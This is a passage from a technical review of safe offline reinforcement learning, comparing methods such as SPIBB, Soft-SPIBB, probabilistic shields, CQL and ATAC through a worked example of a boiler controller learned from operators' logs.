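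With so many repetitions, they could look closely at the bad runs. They reported the average over all runs and the *1%-CVaR*, which is the average over the worst 1% (here, 1,000 runs). Basic RL beat the baseline on average but often produced terrible policies, sometimes even from very large datasets, because some actions still appeared only once or twice. RaMDP, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely recorded actions, matched the best variant of SPIBB on average. However, its 1%-CVaR fell below the baseline on small datasets, and it worked well only in a narrow range of settings. A penalty constant of 0.003 was very effective, while 0.002 gave almost no protection and 0.004 made the agent ignore the goal.

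The relaxed variant of SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs. The original SPIBB did slightly worse, and it fell below the baseline when the threshold N∧ was low and it had only ten recorded trajectories. At N∧ = 20 both were safe, and both came close to the optimum with plenty of data.

The theorem assumes that the baseline collected the data. A repeat of the test checked how much this matters by using data from an agent that moved at random. Both variants still did better than their competitors, but they were no longer completely safe when N∧ was 10 or less and the log held 20 trajectories or fewer. The relaxed variant also no longer did better than the other one. An action that appears often in the baseline's data is one the baseline prefers, so it is probably better than average, but counts from a random agent don't show which actions are better.

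The quality of the baseline made a bigger difference. In a second set of tests, Laroche and colleagues generated random environments with 50 states, and baselines ranging from slightly better than random to nearly optimal. When the baseline was poor, Basic RL and RaMDP beat SPIBB both on average and in their worst runs, because almost any change was an improvement and SPIBB was slow to depart from the baseline. When the baseline was good, only the SPIBB variants were safe by the 1%-CVaR. A competently run plant resembles the good baseline, so this result favours SPIBB in the settings this report considers.

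Counting visits breaks down when the state is a set of continuous measurements, since the log may never contain the same state twice. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*, in which each record of the same action adds up to 1 depending on how close its state is. They combined this with a deep Q-network, which learns values by fitting them to targets. An ordinary target adds the reward to the discounted value of the best-looking next action. SPIBB's version is

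target = r + γ × [Σ π_b(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) over rare a′ + (remaining probability) × max Q(s′, a′) over well-tested a′]

An overestimated rare action can therefore affect the target only in proportion to how often the baseline takes it. Over 300 runs per setting, the ordinary network made the baseline much worse on average, and its worst 10% of runs were as bad as the task allows. The SPIBB network improved on the baseline's average with any threshold N∧ of at least 1, and on the baseline's worst 10% once N∧ reached 8. Laroche and colleagues offer no guarantee for the pseudo-counts. The distance measure behind these counts makes sense when nearby positions behave alike, but would be risky on a boiler where a slightly higher pressure is unsafe.

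### A softer limit and a proof that failed

A hard threshold treats an action with 49 records very differently from one with 50. Later in 2019, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes proposed Soft-SPIBB, which lets the learner change any action's probability but charges more for changes to less-recorded ones. In each state, the new policy must satisfy

Σ e(s, a) × |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε

where the sum runs over actions, e(s, a) is an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of records, and ε is a budget. The algorithm did better than SPIBB in experiments and came with a safety proof, which later papers cited.

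Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that the proof relies on a false assumption. It assumes that uncertainty grows slowly enough between steps that the expected error at the next state and action is at most κ times the current error, for some κ below 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor. Their counterexample has one starting state with one action, which leads to any of n final states with equal probability. If the log contains N visits to the start, the n final states share those N visits. Their average error is at least √n times the error at the start, so the assumption fails whenever √n is greater than 1/γ. When γ is above about 0.71, two final states are enough.

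Such branching is ordinary, and even a boiler that may run either hot or cool after firing has it. Scholl and colleagues also looked for cases where the assumption held in the random environments that Nadjahi and colleagues had used, and found none with a discount factor above 0.6. The counterexample shows that Soft-SPIBB's guarantee was never established, not that the algorithm performs badly.

They then repaired the algorithm by requiring the new policy to look at least as good as the baseline in every state. Each action is judged by the average return that followed it in the log. With this condition, they proved that the return falls by at most εG/(1 − γ) with probability 1 − δ, where G is the largest possible size of a single run's return. The proof assumes that the recorded returns for each state and action are independent. Overlapping stretches of one long run are not independent, so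 a plant's continuous log would violate this assumption too, unless the engineers kept only well-separated stretches.

Scholl and colleagues compared nine algorithms on random environments and on Wet Chicken, where a boat drifts on a river 5 squares long and 5 wide. The reward rises as the boat nears a waterfall at one end, but a boat that goes over restarts at the other end. The current and turbulence vary across the river, so some positions are much less predictable than others. The baseline policy steers to the middle and paddles against the current there, but moves at random 10% of the time.

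Across 10,000 runs, methods that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions had better average performance, while methods that restrict the policy, such as the SPIBB family, mostly had better 1%-CVaR, especially with little data. Within the SPIBB family, a soft variant that restricts only increases in an action's probability did best. Neither this variant nor the relaxed variant of SPIBB that inspired it has a proof of safety. The original SPIBB algorithms performed worst in the family, although they were still far safer than Basic RL.

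Scholl and colleagues chose the settings behind these rankings by trying many values for each algorithm and keeping the best, which required measuring the resulting policies in the true environment. An engineer who has only a log can't do that, yet the settings matter a great deal for the boiler. The repaired soft algorithm did best on Wet Chicken with ε = 1 and δ = 1. With these settings, a policy that always fires at High would use about 0.94 of the budget, so the algorithm could adopt it on the evidence of five clean uses. SPIBB's best threshold on Wet Chicken was 7, which narrowly rules High out.

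### How much data a useful bound needs

After tuning the algorithms for performance, Scholl and colleagues examined how they perform with settings chosen instead to make the bound informative. They wanted a guarantee that the return would fall by no more than 8 on a version of Wet Chicken where the baseline earns 29.5 and the best policy earns 43.1.

For SPIBB, this means solving the theorem for N∧. If we leave out the expected improvement, which nobody knows in advance, the result is

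N∧ = 32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)

Wet Chicken has 25 states and 5 actions. Scholl and colleagues take V = 20, γ = 0.95, ζ = 8 and δ = 0.05 and report N∧ = 1,832,114, but this figure is wrong. Their printed formula omits the square on V, and with the square restored, these values give 80,000 × 25.846, or about 2.07 million. The reported figure matches δ = 0.95, so someone probably entered the confidence level in place of the error probability. The correction strengthens their conclusion that the requirement is hopeless for such a small task. SPIBB would need about two million observations of an action in a given state before changing how often it takes that action there, and the task has 125 state-action pairs. Scholl and colleagues left SPIBB out of the test because it would have returned the baseline.

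They tested the repaired soft algorithm with two formulas for the error. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the number of records, while an inequality by Maurer and Pontil also uses how much the recorded returns vary. The third method, DUIPI, estimates the variance of each action's value and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. All performance figures below are 1%-CVaRs over 10,000 runs.

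| Steps in the log | Soft, Hoeffding | Soft, Maurer–Pontil | Bound for both soft versions | DUIPI | Bound for DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

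Even in their worst runs, the soft versions stayed well above their bound. An owner relying on the bound would plan for a return of 21.5 but get 32 or more with a million steps. With 10,000 steps, about 80 for each state-action pair, none of the methods had moved noticeably away from the baseline.

DUIPI's bound looks much better, reaching the baseline's performance at 100,000 steps and well exceeding it at 500,000. But the calculation approximates the variance, ignores correlations between the values of different actions and assumes that the values follow a normal distribution, so the bound isn't a guarantee in the same sense as the others. The original DUIPI could also choose actions that weren't in the log, such as venting the boiler. Scholl and colleagues called this highly dangerous and added a rule against it.

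Part of the trouble with SPIBB's bound is the factor 2^|S| inside the logarithm, which makes the data requirement grow in proportion to the number of states. It is there because, for all the theorem assumes, an action could lead to any state, and the log has to pin down the probability of each one. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, found a way round this. They break each transition into a series of yes-or-no questions. Did the action lead to state 1? If not, did it lead to state 2? Each question has only two possible answers, and the answers together have the same probabilities as the original transition. The new requirement is

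N∧ = 32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(8|S|²|A|² / δ)

which grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The questions exist only in the proof, so a user can run SPIBB unchanged and claim the stronger guarantee. For Wet Chicken, the requirement drops from 2.07 million to about 1.18 million. For the boiler as the log describes it, with one state, the old formula is actually the lower of the two.

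Wienhöft and colleagues report a roughly tenfold reduction in the data required for an environment with a hundred states. But their formulas give a 4.8-fold reduction in their example, from 100 million records of each action in each state to 21 million. A further refinement, based on the exact distribution of yes-or-no counts, lowers the requirement again but leaves it above 10 million, which they call infeasible in practice.

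In their experiments, they therefore started from an ordinary threshold for SPIBB, calculated the ζ it implies, and used their formulas to find the lower threshold with the same ζ. On the 5 × 5 grid, the refined version began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data. But at such low thresholds ζ is too large to be meaningful, so the test mostly shows that SPIBB does well with a lower threshold in these environments, where the worst outcome is an ordinary loss.

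### When nobody has written the baseline down

SPIBB copies the baseline's probabilities, so they must be known. A programmed controller's probabilities can be read from its code, but human operators can rarely say how often they would choose each setting. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) uses the recorded frequencies instead. If operators chose Medium in 995 out of 10,000 decisions, the estimated probability is 0.0995. The frequencies in the boiler's log happen to match the baseline's probabilities exactly, so SPIBB would produce the same policy as before.

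In general the estimate will be a little off, and that adds to the possible shortfall. If the log contains N separate trajectories, the extra term is

2R/(1 − γ) × √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2N )

where R is the largest reward in absolute size, and the chance that the guarantee fails rises by 2δ′. For the boiler with 10,000 full runs and δ′ = 0.01, it comes to about 16, against a baseline return of 102. In experiments, Simão and colleagues found that SPIBB lost little by using the estimate, and that it clearly outperformed competing methods, particularly with small datasets.

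If the log never contains a certain state, Simão and colleagues assume that the baseline chooses among all actions there with equal probability. This weakness in the estimate matters more for catastrophes than for average return. An operator might know how to handle a sudden pressure surge even if the log contains none. The estimated baseline would vent steam a quarter of the time and fire at High a quarter of the time, and SPIBB would copy it. For a dangerous plant, a better default in unrecorded states would be to shut down or hand over to a person. The theorem doesn't cover that change, but it is about expected return, and such rare states contribute little to that.

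### Adding a shield

The methods so far protect the return, but they protect against bursts only to the extent that the baseline avoids them. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds separate protection against unsafe states. It uses a *shield*, a filter that removes some of the agent's available actions before it picks one. Shields usually need an accurate model of the dangers in the environment, but this one uses a model estimated from the log, with a margin for error.

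As in Petrik and colleagues' method, the true transition probabilities lie, with high probability, within a range around the estimates. The margin on each side is

η = √( ln(2/δ_T) / 2n )

where n is the number of times the log contains the action in that state, and δ_T is the allowed error probability divided by the number of possible transitions. The user then specifies which states are unsafe and which are targets. For each action, the algorithm assumes the worst probabilities within the ranges and calculates the chance of failing to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. If this chance exceeds a limit θ, the shield blocks the action.

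Suppose the boiler either keeps running or bursts after each decision, and that continuing to run counts as reaching the target. With an overall error probability of 0.1, the worst-case burst rates are 1.7% for Low, 5.1% for Medium, 71% for High and 100% for Vent. At θ = 0.2, the shield blocks High and Vent. Galesloot and colleagues then remove the blocked actions from the baseline and divide their probability equally among the permitted ones. SPIBB runs as usual, but copies this shielded baseline. The learner now always chooses Medium, which eliminates the burst rate of one in 200,000 decisions that SPIBB had copied from the operators.

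The shield could do this only because the user had listed the unsafe states and the possible transitions, which the log doesn't contain. The user doesn't need to know how likely each transition is. If the engineers list "burst" but don't realise that High can lead to it, the model sets that probability to zero. High then passes the shield whatever the log contains, and a low enough threshold lets SPIBB choose it every time. If they do list the transition, the shield blocks High, because five clean uses are far too few to show that a burst is unlikely. Asking a plant's owner for this information seems reasonable, since it is much easier for an engineer to know that overfiring can burst a boiler than to know how often it does. However, the method offers no protection against dangers that nobody has thought of.

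The limit θ also does not cap the total failure probability of a policy that takes only permitted actions. The shield evaluates each action assuming that the agent takes the safest available actions afterwards, and it does not count risk already taken. Suppose the agent must get through 100 decisions without a burst. With the ranges above, even Low has a worst-case failure probability of 82%, so no action satisfies θ = 0.2. Galesloot and colleagues' fallback is then to permit the action closest to the limit and any others nearly as good. Their formula for the ranges is loose when an action has no recorded bursts, and they acknowledge that tighter ones may be possible. An exact bound at the same confidence gives Low a worst-case burst rate of 0.056% per use and Medium 0.51%. Firing once at Medium and then at Low for the remaining 99 decisions has a worst-case failure probability of about 6%,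 so the shield permits Medium. It permits Medium at every later decision for the same reason. A policy that chooses Medium all 100 times therefore never takes a blocked action, yet its worst-case failure probability is 40%, twice the limit.

Galesloot and colleagues tested shielded and unshielded versions of SPIBB and DUIPI on four tasks, running each experiment 1,000 times. The tasks were random environments with added traps, Wet Chicken with a large penalty for going over the waterfall, a frozen lake with holes in the ice, and a simplified Pacman game with two ghosts and about 118,000 states. With small datasets, the shielded versions generally had better average returns and 1%-CVaRs. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs were better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On the frozen lake, shielded policies hardly ever had a negative return, which would mean they sometimes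 fell into a hole, but with little data they also never reached the goal. With large datasets, the two versions performed about equally well.

The comparison somewhat favors the shield because the shielded learners had information about unsafe states that the others lacked. The baselines were also not very safe. In three of the four tasks, the baseline moved at random half the time, so the shield had many unsafe choices to remove. A careful operator would make fewer such choices, and the improvement would probably be smaller. SPIBB's threshold in those three tasks was only 3, so the unshielded algorithm would accept five clean uses of High as sufficient evidence.

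More data can also weaken the protection. As the log grows, the ranges narrow and more actions satisfy a fixed θ. In some of the tasks, the shielded baseline performed worse with larger datasets because the shield began to allow risky actions that it had blocked when data were scarce. Galesloot and colleagues had chosen limits that suited small datasets and kept them throughout. An owner who wants the protection to last would have to set θ at the risk they can accept, but a short log may then leave no action that meets it, as with the boiler's 100 decisions.

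## Conservative offline reinforcement learning

SPIBB's counts are of little use when the state is a set of continuous measurements, such as pressure and temperature. Learners for such problems usually estimate Q-values with a neural network, which produces a value for every action in every state, even actions nobody has tried. Conservative offline methods try to keep the learner from acting on those untested estimates. Some use *pessimism*, valuing an uncertain action at the low end of the range consistent with the data. Others keep the new policy close to the recorded behaviour.

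### How a wrong guess spreads

Deep Q-learning trains the network by moving Q(s, a), for each recorded decision, towards the target

r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The Q-learning target takes the reward r and the next state s′ from the log, but its maximum runs over all actions, including any that the log lacks. The target can therefore include an estimate for a state-action pair that the data don't contain, and nothing in the data corrects that estimate. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named the resulting mistake *extrapolation error*.

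The network is as likely to underestimate an action's value as to overestimate it, but taking the maximum tends to select an overestimate. For example, if four actions are equally good and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest of the four estimates is too high by 1.03 on average.

Repeated updates make this much worse. Suppose the boiler's network always estimates Vent's value at 1 unit more than High's, with γ = 0.99. The target for High is then 2.0 + 0.99 × (Q(High) + 1), and Q(High) converges to 299. Without Vent it would converge to 200. The values of Low and Medium also rise by 99, although the log has many accurate records of both. The learner ends up venting every time because the network's guess was slightly off.

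An online learner would soon vent, see the result and correct the estimate. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blondé, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet, 2021) points out that an online learner's data at least roughly keep up with its current policy. An offline dataset never changes, so the policy can move arbitrarily far from it, and the value estimates for the actions the policy prefers can be arbitrarily wrong.

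The value of 200 for High follows correctly from five accurate records, so it contains no extrapolation error in the sense above. A method designed to prevent extrapolation error therefore protects the boiler from High only if it also treats value estimates for actions with very few records as unreliable.

### Three remedies

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), from the same 2018 paper, considers only actions that resemble the data. It trains a second model G to imitate the recorded behaviour, and uses G to decide which actions the learner may compare. For a short list of actions, the rule is

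π(s) = the action with the highest Q(s, a) among those with G(a | s) > τ × max over a′ of G(a′ | s)

where the user chooses τ. In the boiler, Medium is 11% as likely as Low, the operators' favourite, and High is 0.06% as likely. With τ = 0.1 the learner chooses Medium, and with τ = 0.3 it may only choose Low. High becomes available only when τ is below about 0.0006.

For continuous actions, BCQ draws several candidates from G, adjusts each one slightly and picks the one with the highest value. This is a softer limit. If we ignore the adjustments and draw ten candidates from the boiler's operators, at least one is High about 0.5% of the time, ten times the operators' own rate, and the learner then picks it. In general, choosing from n candidates can make an action at most n times as likely as it is in a single draw.

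*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested BCQ and other methods on data from a single behaviour policy, and reported that the existing offline algorithms failed to outperform that policy. A plant's log might also come from a single policy.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou, Tucker and Levine introduced in 2020, changes the values instead of the list of actions. It trains the network to minimise

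α × E[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data) ] + ½ × E[ (Q(s, a_data) − target)² ]

Both averages are over the recorded decisions, and a_data is the recorded action. The second term is the ordinary Q-learning loss. In the first term, the logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it pushes down the values of whichever actions currently have the highest values. Subtracting Q(s, a_data) pushes the values of recorded actions back up. Actions that never appear in the data are only pushed down. A larger α makes the learner more pessimistic.

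TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu proposed in 2021, leaves the values alone and adds a closeness term to the policy's objective. TD3 is a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and BC stands for behaviour cloning, which means training a policy to copy recorded actions. The policy maximises

E[ λ × Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a_data)² ], with λ = c / (average size of Q)

Dividing by the average size of Q keeps the user's constant c meaningful when rewards are large or small, but it doesn't adjust for the scale of the actions. Suppose Low, Medium and High are positions −1, 0 and 1 on a dial, each decision is a separate one-step problem, and c = 2.5. Low then has the best score. If the same settings are at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, High has the best score instead, because the squared distances are a quarter as large. The penalty measures distance on the dial, so a small step past a pressure limit adds very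 little to it.

Each remedy assumes, to some extent, that the people or programs that produced the data performed well. Blondé and colleagues reimplemented leading offline methods, including BCQ and CQL, and compared them on datasets ranging from random behaviour to expert demonstrations. No method did best at both ends of this range. Performance varied most with the settings that control how closely a method keeps to the behaviour in the data. Data from a plant with competent operators is near the expert end, where staying close makes sense, but a user still has to choose how close.

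### A weight the log cannot choose

A simpler form of pessimism scores each action by its recorded mean reward minus a penalty κ/√n, where n is the number of records of that action and the user picks κ.

| Action | Records | Mean reward | Score, κ = 1 | Score, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 1.0 | 0.989 | 0.979 |
| Medium | 995 | 1.2 | 1.168 | 1.137 |
| High | 5 | 2.0 | 1.553 | 1.106 |
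| Vent | 0 | none | −∞ | −∞ |

The learner chooses High with κ = 1 and Medium with κ = 2, switching at κ ≈ 1.93. Above κ ≈ 9.5, it chooses Low because even Medium is too uncertain.

A user could reasonably derive κ from statistics instead of picking a round number, but the result depends on the range of rewards the user assumes. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower bound on an action's mean reward if κ is 1.22 times the width of the range of possible rewards. A user who takes the smallest and largest recorded averages, 1 and 2, as the range gets κ = 1.2 and chooses High. One who allows rewards from 0 to 2 gets 2.4 and chooses Medium. One who knows that a burst gives a reward of −50 gets about 64 and chooses Low. The formula is valid in every case, but this log contains no bursts, so the range has to come from someone who knows what a burst is.

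A weight κ that works on one log may fail on a longer one, as with SPIBB's fixed threshold. With 50 clean uses of High in 100,000 decisions, the learner's choice switches at κ ≈ 6.1, so the learner with κ = 2 now chooses High.

*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes choosing the weight from the log alone as a difficult open question. Trying several weights on the plant means running policies that nobody has shown to be safe.

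CQL does come with a theorem about safe policy improvement, which might seem to settle the matter. Kumar and colleagues prove it for the policy that maximises

ρ̂(π) − α/(1 − γ) × E[ Σₐ π(a | s) × ( π(a | s)/π_b(a | s) − 1 ) ]

where ρ̂ is the return in a model estimated from the data, and the average runs over the states that the policy visits in that model. The fraction is the density ratio, so the penalty is steep for actions the baseline rarely takes. With high probability, the policy's true return is at most ζ below the baseline's. Here ζ combines an allowance for errors in the model, which shrinks as the data grow, with a deduction for the estimated improvement.

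The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a learner that solves the problem exactly. It also assumes that the errors in the estimated rewards and transition probabilities are at most known constants divided by the square root of the number of records. Cheng and colleagues note that the theory behind deep methods such as CQL covers only such simplified cases, so it doesn't apply to the neural networks people use in practice. For a rare disaster, the constants are the weak point, for the same reason as κ. They have to allow for a burst, but constants estimated from the boiler's log won't do so.

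### Improvement across a range of weights

Cheng and colleagues designed their algorithm, ATAC, so that the guarantee depends much less on the weight. ATAC sets up a game between two networks. The actor is the new policy, and the critic f assigns values to actions. For each candidate policy, the critic minimises

L(π, f) + β × E(π, f)

L(π, f) is the average of f(s, π) − f(s, a_data) over the recorded decisions, or how much more value the critic assigns to the new policy's choices than to the recorded ones. E(π, f) measures how badly the critic's values conflict with the recorded rewards and transitions. The critic is therefore trained to be as unfavourable as possible to the new policy relative to the old one, while a larger β forces it to agree more closely with the data. The actor is then chosen to maximise L, with each candidate policy evaluated under its own worst critic.

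The proof that this policy is no worse than the baseline is short.

1. If f is the new policy's true Q-function, L equals (1 − γ) times the true difference in return between the new policy and the baseline.
2. The true Q-function agrees perfectly with the environment, so its E is zero. Since the critic minimises the total, its L can't be higher than the true difference.
3. For the baseline itself, L is zero under any critic, because its choices and the recorded ones have the same average value.
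4. The actor chooses the policy with the highest L, which is therefore at least zero, and the true difference is at least that.

These steps do not depend on β, but they assume that the critic's network can represent the true Q-function of every candidate policy, that the candidates include the baseline, that data are unlimited and that both searches succeed. With only N records, the possible shortfall includes terms proportional to 1/√N and β/N, so the guarantee fails when β is very large.

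Cheng and colleagues' method always gives the baseline a score of zero, as Petrik and colleagues' method does. Earlier pessimistic methods maximised the worst-case return of the new policy alone. Cheng and colleagues show that this approach improves on the baseline only when the user chooses the weight β well. At β = 0, their method ignores rewards and imitates the baseline.

The boiler gives an idea of what β changes. Treat each decision as a separate one-step problem, take the recorded averages as exact and let the critic assign any value. The best policy then gives each action the probability

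π_b(a) × (1 + β × (r(a) − 1.0204))

where 1.0204 is the baseline's mean reward. If this would be negative for some action, that action gets zero and the others adjust.

| β | Low | Medium | High | Mean recorded reward | Decisions per burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.0995 | 0.0005 | 1.02 | 200,000 |
| 1 | 0.882 | 0.117 | 0.001 | 1.02 | 101,000 |
| 10 | 0.716 | 0.278 | 0.005 | 1.06 | 18,500 |
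| 100 | 0 | 0.955 | 0.045 | 1.24 | 2,200 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.597 | 0.403 | 1.52 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 100 |

Every β above zero gives a policy that improves on the baseline, as the proposition states, and the improvement holds even with a penalty of 50 per burst. But all of these policies burst the boiler more often than the baseline does. The objective in CQL's theorem produces the same policies if its weight α is 1/(2β). Both methods penalize a higher density ratio, but High's recorded reward is large enough to outweigh that penalty. SPIBB instead forbids using a rare action more often than the baseline does, and it reached a mean reward of 1.20 on this log without using High more often.

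Cheng and colleagues suggest tuning ATAC by starting at β = 0 and raising it gradually, testing each policy on the real system, until performance drops. They recommend this because no policy along the way should be much worse than the baseline. The procedure seems sensible for ordinary losses, but on the boiler performance rises at every step, so an engineer would probably get no warning before a burst.

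Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on D4RL, a benchmark of simulated robots on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. In one task, a one-legged robot called the hopper has to move forward without falling. Using data from a partly trained policy that scored 44, ATAC reached 86. On a version of the hopper task, it beat the policy that collected the data for every β tested between 0.01 and 10. These were leading results in 2022, though Cheng and colleagues chose β for each dataset by running the policies in the simulator.

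ATAC did much worse with human demonstrations. On recordings of people operating a simulated robot hand, it failed to improve on the demonstrators even with a well-chosen β, as did every other offline method in the comparison. The demonstrators scored 29 for opening a door and 86 for moving a ball to a target, while ATAC scored 2.5 and 0.1. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people's choices depended on more than the current state. If so, no policy in the actor's set matched the baseline, which violates the proof's second assumption. A boiler operator whose choices depend on what happened an hour ago would also violate it.

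### Agents trained on the wrong reward

As a side effect, pessimism can make agents robust to wrong rewards, which bears directly on safety. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. Many agents still learned to behave well in these experiments, which covered five algorithms, dozens of datasets and about 16,000 trained agents.

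The clearest results come from two walking tasks, hopper and the two-legged walker2d. An episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps, so episode length directly measures safety. Each number below is the average episode length over 10 training runs, with 50 test episodes per run.

| Algorithm and data | Data-collecting policy | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward |
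|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC, hopper, random actions | 22 | 79 | 567 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| ATAC, hopper, partly trained policy | 457 | 808 | 840 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| ATAC, hopper, mixture of policies | 197 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 905 | 909 | 910 |
| ATAC, walker2d, partly trained policy | 840 | 977 | 990 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |
| CQL, walker2d, partly trained policy | 840 | 991 | 130 | 105 | 87 | 322 |

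In the first row, the data came from a robot that moved at random and fell after 22 steps. An agent trained on this data learned to stay upright for 959 steps, even though it earned more reward for doing the task badly.

Li and colleagues attribute this to how a pessimistic learner treats short recordings. When a robot fell, its recording stopped early, so the data don't show what comes after. A pessimistic learner assigns low values to places where the data run out. It can avoid them only by following the kind of behaviour that produced long recordings, whatever the reward. They call this tendency a *survival instinct* and demonstrate it in a small grid with lava and a key, using a penalty proportional to 1/√n like the one in the boiler example. The agent reached the key with all three wrong rewards. An agent that only copied the data failed, because an action can be common in the data and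 still lead somewhere the data don't cover.

They also prove a general version, in which each state-action pair has a cost of 1 if the data distribution never includes it and 0 otherwise. Among the policies whose expected discounted cost is zero, a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises the reward it was given, even if that reward is wrong. It therefore stays within the support of the data over the long run, and the probability that it leaves shrinks as pessimism and data increase. If the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, the learned policy is safe with high probability. For it to perform well too, the policies that stay within the data must all be nearly as good as the best one.

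Some of the experiments don't meet that further condition. In the hopper data from a mixture of policies, a robot can stay within the data in many ways. The agent trained on reversed rewards still lasted about 910 steps but scored only 48, compared with 102 for the agent trained on the true reward. It had learned to stay up without making much progress. In a third task, halfcheetah, every recording is 1,000 steps long, so recording length carries no information. In most cases there, agents trained on wrong rewards did no better than the data-collecting policy.

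Some widely used algorithms aren't pessimistic enough. Judging by the last row of the table, CQL with wrong rewards did badly on walker2d for every dataset except the expert one. Li and colleagues also chose each algorithm's pessimism weight separately for each dataset and each wrong reward by measuring the true score in the simulator, which a user without the true reward couldn't have done.

For the wrong-reward agents, the experimenters also deleted the final step of each fall from the data, because the learner could otherwise "stay within the data" by falling over. With the true reward, this deletion alone raised ATAC's average on the random hopper data from 79 steps to 567 (see the column "True reward, falls removed"). Li and colleagues argue that a survival instinct could let agents learn from good behaviour alone, for example in medicine, where nobody should harm patients to collect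 data. That may hold where someone intervenes before the harm. In the hopper data, however, the robot had fallen repeatedly, and each recording that stopped early marked a place where it had fallen.

The boiler's log has no such marks. All five uses of High led to another ordinary decision, so a learner that always chooses High stays within the support of the data. Deleting failures could even make High look safer than it is. In a simulator where the same action in the same state always has the same result, deleting a fall also deletes the action that caused it. But if High bursts the boiler once in 100 uses, deleting the bursts leaves the 99 uses without one, and High looks perfectly safe. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the recorded next states follow the true transition probabilities.

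Li and colleagues tested the safety claim separately on Safety Gymnasium, where simulated vehicles and robots incur a cost for entering hazards and similar mistakes. They deleted every step with a cost and ran ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 of 16 tasks. The best specialised method for each task, which was given all the data and the limit, did so on 7. ATAC's failures were sometimes worse, reaching almost six times the limit on one task where the specialised method reached 2.5 times. The limit was an average total cost of about 34 per episode, so a method can meet it and still make far more mistakes than a boiler's owner could accept.

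### Learning from recorded violations

Offline safe reinforcement learning uses those costs instead of deleting them. Each record has a cost c as well as a reward, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return whose expected total cost is at most a limit κ (not the penalty weight above). Most work compares methods on Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), a benchmark of simulated tasks.

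A standard approach subtracts a penalty of λ per unit of cost from the reward. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say that earlier versions of this approach tend to oscillate or to settle on policies so cautious that they earn almost no reward. Using old data to judge whether a policy meets the cost limit is also unreliable. Their method, O3SRL, repeats two steps.

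1. Replace each recorded reward with r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ), and run any offline method on the result.
2. Raise or lower λ according to how the resulting policy does, so that cost becomes expensive when the policy breaks the limit.

Chemingui and colleagues prove that repeating this leads to an approximate solution, with an error that depends on how good the offline method is and how long the procedure runs. The solution is a mixture of policies that meets the cost limit on average, so some of the policies may exceed it. In practice, the algorithm chooses among a few fixed penalty weights, which avoids estimating each policy's cost separately. The researchers report that two weights were enough for leading results on DSRL, including under strict limits, and that more than five added little.

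The boiler's recorded costs are all zero, so step 1 only adds the same constant to every reward, and whether the learner avoids High depends entirely on the offline method. If the log had a sixth use of High that ended in a burst, with a cost of 1, High's average would become 2.0 − λ/6 before adding the constant. Medium would then be the better choice for any λ above 4.8.

An expected total also gives little information about any single moment. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether some policy could avoid all future violations from each state. It assigns a hazard of −1 to safe states and 25 to violations, and trains a network to estimate the worst hazard ahead. The learner increases the reward where that estimate is zero or below, and reduces the hazard elsewhere.

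In both cases, a closeness term like the one in TD3+BC keeps the policy near the recorded actions. A common alternative copies recorded actions with weights that grow exponentially with their estimated advantage, so a few overestimated actions can dominate. Keswani and colleagues prove that errors in the values affect their own updates much less. Their policy also samples actions closer to typical recorded behaviour when the estimated hazard rises. They report that it met the cost limits on every DSRL task they tested and matched or beat other methods' returns.

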